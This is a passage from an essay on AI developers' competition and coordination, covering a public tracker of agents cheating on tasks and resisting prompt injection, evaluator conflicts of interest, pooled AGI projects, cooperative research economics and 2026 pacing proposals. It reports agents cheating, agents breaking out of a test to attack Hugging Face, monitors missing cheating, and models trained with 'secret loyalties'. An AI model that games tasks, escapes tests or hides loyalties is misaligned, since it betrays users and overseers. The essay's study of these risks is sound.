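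| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the best and worst models.

Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety as well as capability, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Amodei used the same phrase for companies copying each other's responsible practices. Published scores could help fill a gap in Zuckerberg's argument about customers, because before giving an agent work, a business can now learn that it often cheats.

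It is too early to know whether the tracker will change what developers do. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but their developers had built these models before the tracker appeared. Developers also already had a commercial reason to reduce cheating. It would be better evidence if a developer near the bottom delayed a release to improve its score, or improved faster on the hazards Gray Swan publishes than on similar unpublished ones.

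Gray Swan also measures how easily users can trick models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Resistance to such tricks mostly protects people other than the buyer, so pressure to improve these scores would have to come mainly from governments, insurers or the developers' own employees.

A developer can also choose which scores to advertise. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. When attackers had 15 different attacks to try, they succeeded 2.3% of the time against Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A developer can also raise its score by training its model on the test, without making the model much safer. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to prevent this.

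### Finding a neutral arbiter

Gray Swan says that it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, as Faisal points out. Kolter has a more direct conflict of interest. He chairs the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI's model came first in the cheating test. OpenAI publicly mentioned his work for Gray Swan when he joined its board, and the conflict does not show that the test was biased. Still, Anthropic or Google would be unlikely to accept an OpenAI director as the judge of a dispute with OpenAI.

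Other evaluators have ties to developers too. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, got 32% of its 2025 revenue from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It took no money from the companies themselves.

Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose if a competitor of the company they are testing owns part of them, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. A developer could then criticise a rival through an evaluator that appeared independent. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard can't stop evaluators from being lenient in the hope that a developer will give them access again.

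Government institutes are better placed to evaluate developers' models, because they don't sell models or depend on developers for income. The UK's AI Security Institute has compared cheating by models from several developers. OpenAI suggested that the institute and its American counterpart could help to standardise future tests in which developers evaluate each other's models.

### Why rivals may exaggerate or miss faults

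A company that finds a fault in a rival's model can benefit from exaggerating it. In 2025, OpenAI used an automatic grader to score jailbreak tests, and Anthropic's Claude models did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. After reading the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors, because the grader often scored a polite change of subject as compliance. In one case, a landlord wanted a respectable way to turn away families and disabled people. Opus 4 instead listed lawful ways to choose tenants and explained the landlord's duties under fair housing law, but the grader counted this as a failure. OpenAI published the correction, but a less honest company could have published only the scores.

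Two companies that test each other may also be too lenient. Each knows that the other will publish a report on its models, and both benefit if the public concludes that the industry checks itself. The 2025 reports did criticise specific models, so there is no sign that the companies agreed to be lenient. But tests exchanged by two willing companies are weak evidence of what a hostile critic would find.

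Rivals also can't inspect what a company has not released. OpenAI tested the Claude models through the same public service that customers use, but a model can be dangerous long before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and no rival had been in a position to warn anyone beforehand. Hugging Face noticed and disclosed the attack, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

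Earlier access would be hard to arrange, because a company that tests a rival's unreleased model learns how capable it is and could train its own model on the answers. Even access to public models depends on the developer's goodwill. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing. An independent third party could test unreleased models and keep the companies' secrets, but both companies would have to trust it.

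Finally, rivals may overlook the same faults. Suppose each company's tests miss 30% of dangerous faults. If the companies miss faults independently, 9% go undetected by two companies and almost none by five. But if there is an even chance that all the companies share blind spots, then on average 19.5% go undetected by two companies and about 15% by five. Adding more companies would never bring the figure below 15%.

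AI developers probably share some blind spots, because they train similar models in similar ways and hire researchers from one another. Even the testers use similar tools, as OpenAI graded jailbreaks automatically and UK AISI used a language model to look for cheating. UK AISI warns that its monitor may miss some cases, so the true rates of cheating could be higher. If every developer adopted Petri, they would avoid building the same tool several times, but they might all miss whatever Petri misses. Duplicated testing is therefore most useful when the testers work differently, and a pooled project could get some of that benefit by paying separate teams to test its models with their own methods.

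## The case for one pooled project, and the case against it

A pooled project would replace several AGI developers with one, either by merging them or by closing all but the leader. It would end the race between those developers and let their researchers share what they know. It would also give one organisation control of a technology that nobody else in the country could match. Some proposals are national and others international. OpenAI once promised to join a competitor's project if the competitor came close to AGI first.

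### A national project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) quotes both and argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are leading AI policy astray. The commission made racing the purpose of its proposed project, so the project might end the race between OpenAI and Google but intensify the one with China.

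The United States has not merged its AGI developers. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. In July 2026 federal agencies committed more than $5bn to the programme, which covers 278 projects, according to Stan (2026) in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. American officials compare its urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project's, according to 虎嗅网's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). But universities lead 168 of the projects and companies only 19, and the projects apply AI to subjects such as nuclear energy and new materials. In October Trump also named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force. The force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so it could hardly order companies to merge.

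Others want the government to own the developers, which is a separate proposal from pooling them. Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman argues that oligarchs can't be trusted with technology as dangerous as AI. Adam Thierer opposes government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and notes that people call for central control in every major technological revolution.

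A government could own part of every developer and leave them all competing. When one developer took business from another, the government would lose on one stake what it gained on the other, so it would have some reason to discourage duplicated research. But if its stakes were small, it could do little to stop the duplication.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

Developers could also pool their work voluntarily. In its Charter, which dates from April 2018 according to Willison (2026), OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Its stated reason is a fear that the last stage of AGI development will become a race without time for safety precautions.

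The promise soon conflicted with OpenAI's need for money. Amodei, who still worked at OpenAI in 2019, made preserving the clause his top safety demand while the company was negotiating an investment from Microsoft. He then found that the deal let Microsoft block any such merger, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, the magazine reported that Altman denied the provision existed and that Amodei read it aloud to him. Amodei now runs a rival company, and his notes were one of the magazine's main sources.

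In November 2023, OpenAI's board asked Amodei about merging the company with Anthropic as part of an effort to recruit him to replace Altman as chief executive, but the idea didn't get very far, according to Palazzolo in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*.

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, does not repeat the promise. He expects only that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, noticed the omission. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, so it had not formally withdrawn the promise. That month, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The developers would not necessarily have to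 merge their projects under such an organisation.

Even without Microsoft's veto, the clause was a weak commitment. OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough to deserve help, and its investors stood to lose a great deal if it said yes. The clause also binds no other developer. If OpenAI joined Anthropic while Google carried on, the race would continue with one fewer competitor. That could still help, since in Gan's model catastrophe is less likely with two racing developers than with three.

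### What pooling could save, and what it could lose

A pooled project could train one large model where five companies now train five. Suppose five equally large developers each spend a tenth of their research compute on final training runs, roughly OpenAI's share in 2024. Replacing their five runs with one of the same size would save only 8% of their combined research compute.

Most of the potential saving is in the other nine-tenths, because much of it goes on experiments and all the researchers in a pooled project could learn which ones had failed. A pooled project would also have more compute than any company has now. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five American developers together were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, about three and a half times as many as OpenAI alone.

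These savings would be worth little if the project backed the wrong approach. In an online discussion of pooled AGI projects, one participant cited nuclear fusion as a warning, arguing that many groups were trying different reactor designs in the 1960s until supporters of one design, the tokamak, won most of the government money for about half a century by promising results from a much larger machine. Progress slowed, and better designs may have gone undiscovered.

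Another participant replied that fusion was simply hard, and that the recent boom in private fusion companies depended on better magnets, materials and electronics than anyone had in the 1960s. That may explain why the early reactors failed, but it doesn't show that governments were right to neglect alternatives to the tokamak. By one participant's rough estimate, half of the new companies use other designs.

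A pooled project would probably be more bureaucratic too. Its managers would make thousands of small decisions about hiring, code and which failed experiments to repeat, and outsiders would have no similar organisation to compare it with. Today, if one developer makes these decisions badly, outsiders can tell because its competitors release better models.

### Racing at home and abroad

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar compare one American AGI project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, published it. Davidson and Hadshar consider the effects on racing, the concentration of power and the security of AI models.

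They expect a single project to reduce racing between Western companies. Gan's formula suggests the effect could be large, because a lone developer with no foreign competitor would be as willing to wait as several developers under a common rule.

Davidson and Hadshar think the real benefit would be smaller, because the alternative need not be an unrestrained race. Governments could regulate several companies, and competitors have reasons to examine each other's models and publish safety research. They call it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing. That now looks optimistic, since in late 2026 Amodei was still asking for legislation to limit the pace of frontier AI.

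The effect on China is harder to predict. If pooling compute lengthened the American lead, the United States could slow down when AI became most dangerous. But suppose the lead is eight months and pooling brings AGI forward by four months. If China responds by pooling its own developers and also gains four months, the lead is still eight months and everyone has less time to prepare. Davidson and Hadshar also worry that China might try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if American politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to pause even with a long lead.

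Some of the essay's critics would welcome a project that slowed everyone down. One argued that every extra AGI project is another chance to build an AI that harms people on purpose, and that one such AI could be enough for a catastrophe. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of building one, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23%.

One of the essay's authors replied that a single careful developer might make all the others safer. It could share a reliable way to control AI, or show by experiment that ordinary training methods produce AI that seeks power. The author expected this effect to dominate for a few years, but thought it could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons.

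The blogger beren gives a related reason to prefer several AIs of similar power. If one AI takes over the world, its developers must get its goals right the first time, but if many coexist, people can learn from the faults of the first and correct them in the next. Beren points out that researchers in 2015 could not have designed a way to control GPT-4 without having seen a model like it. But this too depends on whether the other AIs could contain a dangerous one, and people may not get a second attempt if attack is much easier than defence.

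An intermediate number of projects is also an option. In a later exchange about the essay, one participant wrote that two projects were probably better than one, and probably better than six.

### Who would control it

Davidson and Hadshar object to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any company has now, and no domestic competitor with the knowledge and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. Ordinary people and businesses might get worse AI, because the project would not need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors. It would probably also work more closely with the US government than several companies could, if only because a president has limited time for each company.

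The worst outcome they consider is a coup. The leaders of a project could train its AI to favour them secretly, so that an AI adviser used throughout the government subtly served a small group. Davidson and Hadshar call such hidden biases "secret loyalties", and think a single project could install them more easily because fewer independent experts could find them. They add that fierce competition could also make it easier for a company to install them, by giving its chief executive an excuse to skip proper checks.

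Power over AI is already concentrated. Gibbons compares the heads of the frontier companies with an American president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Altman and Amodei can each release a model that other people might use to cause great harm. A pooled project would reduce the number of people making such decisions, which helps if the danger is that one of them will be reckless but makes things worse if the danger is that one will want to rule.

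The project could have limited powers. One proposal, made in the discussion of the essay, is for a single body to do only the largest training runs, called pre-training, along with safety tests and the further training those tests require. More than five private companies would then adapt its models and compete to sell them. The body could not sell products, charge monopoly prices or spend profits on political lobbying. Davidson and Hadshar mention a similar design in their essay, but doubt that such rules would last. Companies have to sell good products to survive, whereas a government can cancel a rule. They ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became extremely powerful.

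This is the best argument against a national project. The project's supporters would have to design limits that still worked when it had the world's most capable AI and the government's backing.

### One target or several

The third question is whether thieves could steal the model. A trained model consists of a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run it without paying for the training. A single project could spend more on protecting its weights and call on government security experts. It would also have fewer systems to defend.

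Critics of the essay stress that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. One imagined attackers with a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If there were three projects and the attackers divided their effort, their chance of success against each might fall to 33%, but the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. For the three together to be as safe as the single project, each would have to limit its own risk to about 21%.

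The calculation assumes that the three models are equally worth stealing. If two of the projects were well behind the third, a thief who broke into the weakest would get an inferior model. But more evenly matched projects are better checks on each other's power, even though they give a thief more ways to obtain a frontier model.

One of the essay's authors replied that what matters is whether each project is secure enough, and expected the US government to be able to protect two to five projects against very capable attackers. A single project might also be large enough to be harder to protect. Three companies with 100 employees each would have 300 people who could leak secrets, while a national project determined to beat China might have 1,000.

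Davidson and Hadshar also expect China to try harder to steal from a national project. One critic answered that a model of a given capability is equally valuable to a thief no matter who built it. But a government that merged its whole AI industry would show China how important it thought AGI was, and China might then try harder to steal its models.

### A tentative verdict

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that it is very unclear whether a single western project would be better than several. Their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They doubt that it would make losing control of AI much less likely. They also doubt that it would help the United States reach AGI before China, since they expect China to speed up in response.

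They say they could be wrong if governments fail to regulate competing companies or protect them from theft, if China lacks the chips to respond, or if someone designs a single project that could not abuse its power. They put the probability of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and a reader who thinks it is far higher might accept more risk of dictatorship to reduce it. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

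### An international project

An international project could answer the objection about power by giving other countries a say. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) models such a project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. It presents Intelsat as a useful alternative to the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce rather than war or pure science.

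Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a project that would be founded by the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to chipmaking (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide everyday matters alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

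Members would agree not to train models above a set amount of compute, initially 10²⁷ calculations, without the project's permission. Half the project's data centres would be in the United States, and leaders from every founding country could shut down any of them. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, so that none could take the model for itself. Other countries would receive a share of the profits if they did not attack members or train large models without permission. China could join, but not as a founder.

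The plan suggests that the United States might accept these limits to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its chip supply. Its allies would get some influence over a technology that might otherwise leave them powerless. But American leaders would accept the limits only if they believed AGI was close and extremely important, and the United States would still be in charge from day to day.

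The plan's author has since become more hesitant, because AI may speed up its own development less than expected and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe. Forethought does not currently plan to continue this line of work.

A single project that included China on equal terms would do more to end the race. Davidson and Hadshar see a stronger case for combining the American and Chinese efforts than for merging American companies, because the US government can regulate its own companies but not China's. But they think the two countries are very unlikely to agree. Each would suspect the other of passing the shared findings to a secret project at home.

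### When pooling would reduce duplication

A pooled project would reduce duplication only if it replaced other developers' research. If the US government started its own AGI project and let the existing companies continue, it might only add another team repeating the same experiments. The Intelsat plan avoids this by restricting large training runs outside the project. But the plan also lets the project hire more than one company, and those companies could duplicate each other's work as they do now.

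Researchers would also have to know what their colleagues had already tried. Sharing that information conflicts with security, because the easiest way to limit the damage a spy can do is to let each employee see only a small part of the research. A project with very strict secrecy between teams might protect its discoveries well, but its teams could still repeat each other's failed experiments.

A single body that did only the largest training runs would end duplication of those runs and of the experiments that prepare for them. The companies adapting its models would still compete, so they might independently discover the same ways to improve the models at programming or scientific reasoning.

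Rival teams can form inside one organisation too. They compete for compute, staff and promotion, and a team that fears losing its funding has a reason to hide its failures. Suppose two teams each plan 100 experiments, and 60 appear in both plans. If they compare plans first and share their results, they need only 140 experiments between them, but if each waits until it has something impressive to show, they will run all 200. A few of the 60 may be worth repeating as a check. The director of a pooled project could decide which ones and make every team record its failures where the others can see them, whereas nobody has that authority over both OpenAI and Google.

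## The case for shared research and common limits

Separate companies can share research without anyone directing them all if each expects to gain from the exchange. Under the middle view, OpenAI, Google and the others would remain competitors but do some research together, especially on safety, and all would face the same limits on speed. Economists have studied joint research since the 1980s, when American and European governments began to let competitors do more of it, but the theory of common limits on speed is much newer.

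### When companies that cooperate do more research

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) presents an influential model in which two firms decide together how much research to do but still compete for customers. Research lowers a firm's production costs, and its rival gets part of the benefit for free. With a 30% spillover, for example, research that cuts a firm's unit cost by $10 also cuts its rival's by $3.

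One firm's research therefore affects its rival in two ways. It lowers the firm's own costs, so the firm sells more, partly by taking customers from the rival (business stealing). But the spillover also lowers the rival's costs, which helps the rival sell more. In this model, a $1 cut in a firm's own cost raises its sales by twice as much as a $1 cut in its competitor's cost reduces them, so the two effects on the rival's sales cancel when half the cost reduction spills over.

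A firm that chooses its research alone ignores how that research helps and hurts the other firm. Two firms that choose together, to maximise their joint profit, take both effects into account. If more than half the benefit spills over, each firm's research helps the other on balance, so they do more of it than they would separately. They do less if under half spills over, because each firm's research then hurts the other on balance.

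The next table shows how far each firm's research cuts its own unit cost, using d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's formulas and the market from the earlier monopolist example. In that market, customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P dollars, and each unit costs $60 to make. To cut its own unit cost by x dollars, a firm spends 2x² dollars on research.

| Share of the benefit that spills over | Each firm chooses alone | Firms choose together | Best for society |
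|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4.55 | $2.90 | $7.32 |
| 50% | $3.81 | $3.81 | $10.43 |
| 80% | $3.03 | $4.88 | $15.13 |

Cooperation on research benefits customers when the spillover is 80%, as the price falls from $69.70 to $67.50, but hurts them when it is 20%, as the price rises to $71. If the firms also set their sales together, the price at an 80% spillover is about $75, even though they do more research than before. This is the economic reason for letting competitors cooperate on research but not on sales. In a correction to the paper, d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) clarified that when spillovers are small, full competition brings research closest to the best level for society.

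In the model, one firm's findings always add to the other's, so none of these results depends on avoiding duplication. Any saving from not repeating experiments would be an extra benefit.

The correction also suggests which research to share. General research usually benefits other firms more than work on a particular product does, and much AI safety research is general. A developer that publishes a better way to detect deception helps its competitors and probably takes few customers from them. The developer also benefits if its competitors become less likely to cause a catastrophe. Developers that coordinated their safety research would therefore probably do more of it.

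Coordinating capability research is riskier. If developers can keep their methods secret, spillovers are small and coordination should reduce capability research, which supporters of pacing would welcome. If methods leak as quickly as the idea behind OpenAI's o1 did, spillovers may exceed one-half, in which case coordination would increase capability research. The extra research appears as a gain in the table because the figures are based on the assumption that research does no harm.

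### What the American chipmakers saved

In 1987, 14 American chipmakers that were losing ground to Japanese competitors founded a research consortium called SEMATECH. The US Defense Department paid almost half of its budget of about $200m a year. Each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1m and a maximum of $15m, and members lent the consortium more than half of its technical staff. SEMATECH worked on manufacturing methods. It did not design or sell chips, and its members could do whatever other research they liked.

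In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) considered two explanations of what members gained from SEMATECH. It may have committed them to research that would benefit the whole group but that none would have funded alone, in which case their total research spending should have risen. Or it may have let them share results that each would otherwise have paid for separately, in which case their spending should have fallen.

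Irwin and Klenow compared members of the SEMATECH consortium with other American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for good and bad years in the industry. Membership seemed to reduce research spending by about 1.4% of sales. In 1991, members in the sample spent $2.2bn on research, about $300m less than they would have spent without SEMATECH. That was 9% of the industry's research spending. Irwin and Klenow concluded that the consortium had mainly reduced duplication.

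The estimate is shaky because the sample included only six of the 14 members, and they had chosen to join, so they may have differed from other companies in ways the comparison missed. Irwin and Klenow also asked all the members directly, but only five replied. Three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang (2003) reran the calculations on the original data. The reduction of about one percentage point that Irwin and Klenow had reported almost disappeared when they gave every company equal weight, but they still found a reduction of about 1.5% of sales when they gave larger companies more weight.

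Flamm and Wang also doubt that lower spending shows less duplication. The theory of cooperative research predicts that firms with small spillovers may cut their research when they coordinate it, even if they were not repeating each other's work. Sharing can also lead to more research. Suppose two companies each need to complete the same three preliminary projects before developing their own products. Both may give up if each must pay for everything alone, but go ahead if they split the preliminary costs.

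SEMATECH's members evidently found it useful. They contributed more after the government subsidy ended in 1996 than they had before. But three members had left by 1993, complaining that it had shifted from developing advanced manufacturing processes to giving money to equipment makers.

The $300m saving was about 12% of what the members in the sample would otherwise have spent. The same percentage of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 would be about $2.3bn. AI developers might save less, because their training methods are a large part of what makes their products better. Chipmakers could share manufacturing methods and still compete on their designs. AI developers could more easily share safety tests and ways of protecting models from theft.

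SEMATECH also did nothing to slow its industry. One of its first aims was to make the lines on chips less than a third as wide, so each chip could hold more circuits. The middle view therefore includes common limits as well as shared research.

### When two rivals will slow down

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each company can advance at any speed up to a maximum and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents what safety researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a steady rate slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger as long as both companies' AI stays at or below the threshold. If either company's AI goes above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits.

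Suppose that research at full speed makes a company's profit grow by 20% a year and its rival's shrink by 10% a year. The safety threshold rises at half the companies' top speed, and the risk of disaster is the same however far they exceed it. If both companies race, each one's profit grows by 10% a year until there is a disaster. If both keep level with the threshold, their profits grow by 5% a year and there is no disaster. Both companies therefore prefer racing if the risk is below 5% a year, and keeping level with the threshold if it is higher.

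But a company can't decide whether its rival races. Suppose it has a small lead over a rival that will race whatever happens. If it briefly slows to the pace of the safety threshold, its growth falls by ten percentage points, but neither company is in danger until the rival catches up. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the risk it avoids is above 10% a year.

| Risk of disaster above the safety threshold | What the companies can settle into |
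|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| From 5% to 10% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 10% a year | Only pacing |

In the middle range, the companies can get stuck in a race that neither wants. In one case that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. A common limit would be easiest to maintain here, because a company that trusted its rival to obey the limit would want to obey it too. They might not need a contract, since each could keep to the safe pace as long as the other did, and otherwise race.

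When the risk is below 5%, a limit would need outside enforcement. The public might still want a limit, because the companies in this model count only their own lost profits.

The percentages in the example are invented, and the boundaries depend on them. If profits responded to research five times as strongly, the boundaries would be 25% and 50% a year. Companies in a very fast-growing industry might therefore keep racing at risks most people would find appalling. Gan's estimate of the racing hurdle also suggests that self-interest alone would rarely make developers wait.

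Shared safety research would make restraint easier. If the safety threshold rose at three-quarters of the companies' top speed instead of half, they would give up less growth by keeping level with it, and the boundaries in the example would fall to 2.5% and 5%. This is the best argument for combining the two halves of the middle view, though it assumes that safety research makes steady progress and that the companies can tell where the threshold is.

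The appeal of a pause also depends on how far AI has passed the threshold. If it is only a little above, the companies can pause until safety research catches up. If it is far above, pausing means a long wait without growth, and the risk continues during the wait because the dangerous AI already exists, so the leader may prefer to race on. Developers that delay an agreement until the danger is obvious could therefore find that they no longer want to keep it.

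### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how capable those models are. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model by assuming that each company's progress stays hidden for a fixed time.

A company that secretly breaks the agreed pace gains a lead before its rival finds out. The rival can then speed up too, but it can't go any faster than the company in front, so it never closes the gap. The longer progress stays hidden, the larger this lead becomes and the more tempting it is to cheat.

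In the example, companies discount future profits by 15% a year. If the risk is 5.5%, pacing lasts only when progress stays hidden for no more than about a year. At 7.5%, racing is less attractive, so pacing lasts even when progress stays hidden for up to about six years. Above 10%, pacing can last however long progress stays hidden.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting outsiders track their internal research. One such outsider is an embedded evaluator, an independent expert who works inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. If evaluators reported each company's progress promptly, rivals would not have to wait for a release to learn that somebody had broken the agreement.

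### What the developers did in 2026

The employees' statement "Pacing the Frontier", of July 2026, asked for tools that would make pacing possible, and it had 1,386 signatures by September. That month, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each developer would accept embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

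Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which persuaded him that similar but more capable agents could soon do enormous damage. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he argued that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

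Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The second step requires the competitors to take part, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government help.

On September 29, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei says it also recommends steps similar to embedded evaluation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead,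 project optimism and police yourselves." Better supervision may make the companies safer, but they have not agreed to slow down.

In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block dangerous models and would make developers wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will also hold each model that "advances the frontier" for 14 days before using it for capability research, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

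Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. The two assessments are compatible because Anthropic may give up a good part of its lead while its other research and its competitors' training continue.

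The group's estimates for the waiting periods are larger. The group assumes that developers apply each period throughout the takeoff, when AI is taking over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

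These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that a modest rule slowing the use of AI in research would do more than a longer delay to one training run. Lifland would like a waiting period longer than 90 days and also favours limits on the compute developers use for AI research.

### Would the limits protect the public or the leaders?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. The Trump administration has made the harsher charge that supporters of pacing are "moat-digging", or using safety rules to keep competitors out.

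SEMATECH shows how this could happen even without bad intentions. Its minimum fee took a larger share of sales from companies that sold less than $100m of chips a year, and its maximum fee favoured the largest. Some smaller firms said they couldn't afford to join. At first, SEMATECH also made equipment makers wait a year before selling products developed with its help to non-members. It dropped that rule in 1991 after heavy criticism.

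Whether limits on AI would protect the leading developers depends on how the limits are designed. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a small developer a larger share of its budget. An equal delay for everyone would preserve the current ranking. But a waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier would slow the leaders and let others catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, too, the company that is behind keeps racing until it draws level. A leader that accepted such a rule would be giving up its advantage, so it would be hard to accuse it of using regulation to keep competitors out. That accusation is more plausible for rules that require expensive paperwork from every company, however far behind.

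The theory of cooperative research partly supports the consumers who sued four developers over the push for pacing. It predicts that when spillovers are small, firms that coordinate their research do less of it and customers pay more. But the theory leaves out danger to the public, so it can't show whether customers would be better off with faster, riskier products.

Some people think existing law already allows narrow cooperation on safety. Since 1984, research consortia that register with the US government have had a partial exemption from competition law. SEMATECH operated under this exemption, and sharing safety tests or ways to protect models from theft looks much like SEMATECH's work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without waiting for a new law.

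SEMATECH never restricted its members' own research, so it is a weaker precedent for developers agreeing among themselves on a maximum speed than for sharing safety research. Legislation would avoid much of the problem, because companies that obey a legal limit have not made a private agreement to restrict competition. It would also bind developers that disagree with the limit.

The most important of these is Zuckerberg's Meta, which signed the White House Accord but would let each company set its own pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that is enough when the risk is so high that a leader would slow down alone. When the risk is moderate, a company that is certain to race gives its rival a reason to race too. Meta had about a sixth of the combined compute of the five largest American developers at the end of 2025, so the others could hardly ignore it.

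American legislation would not bind Chinese developers either. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the United States slowed down alone by more than that, it would lose its lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. He would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. But the year or two he hopes to gain is longer than the lead he describes, so his plan probably depends on China slowing down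 too.

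## What earlier research races show

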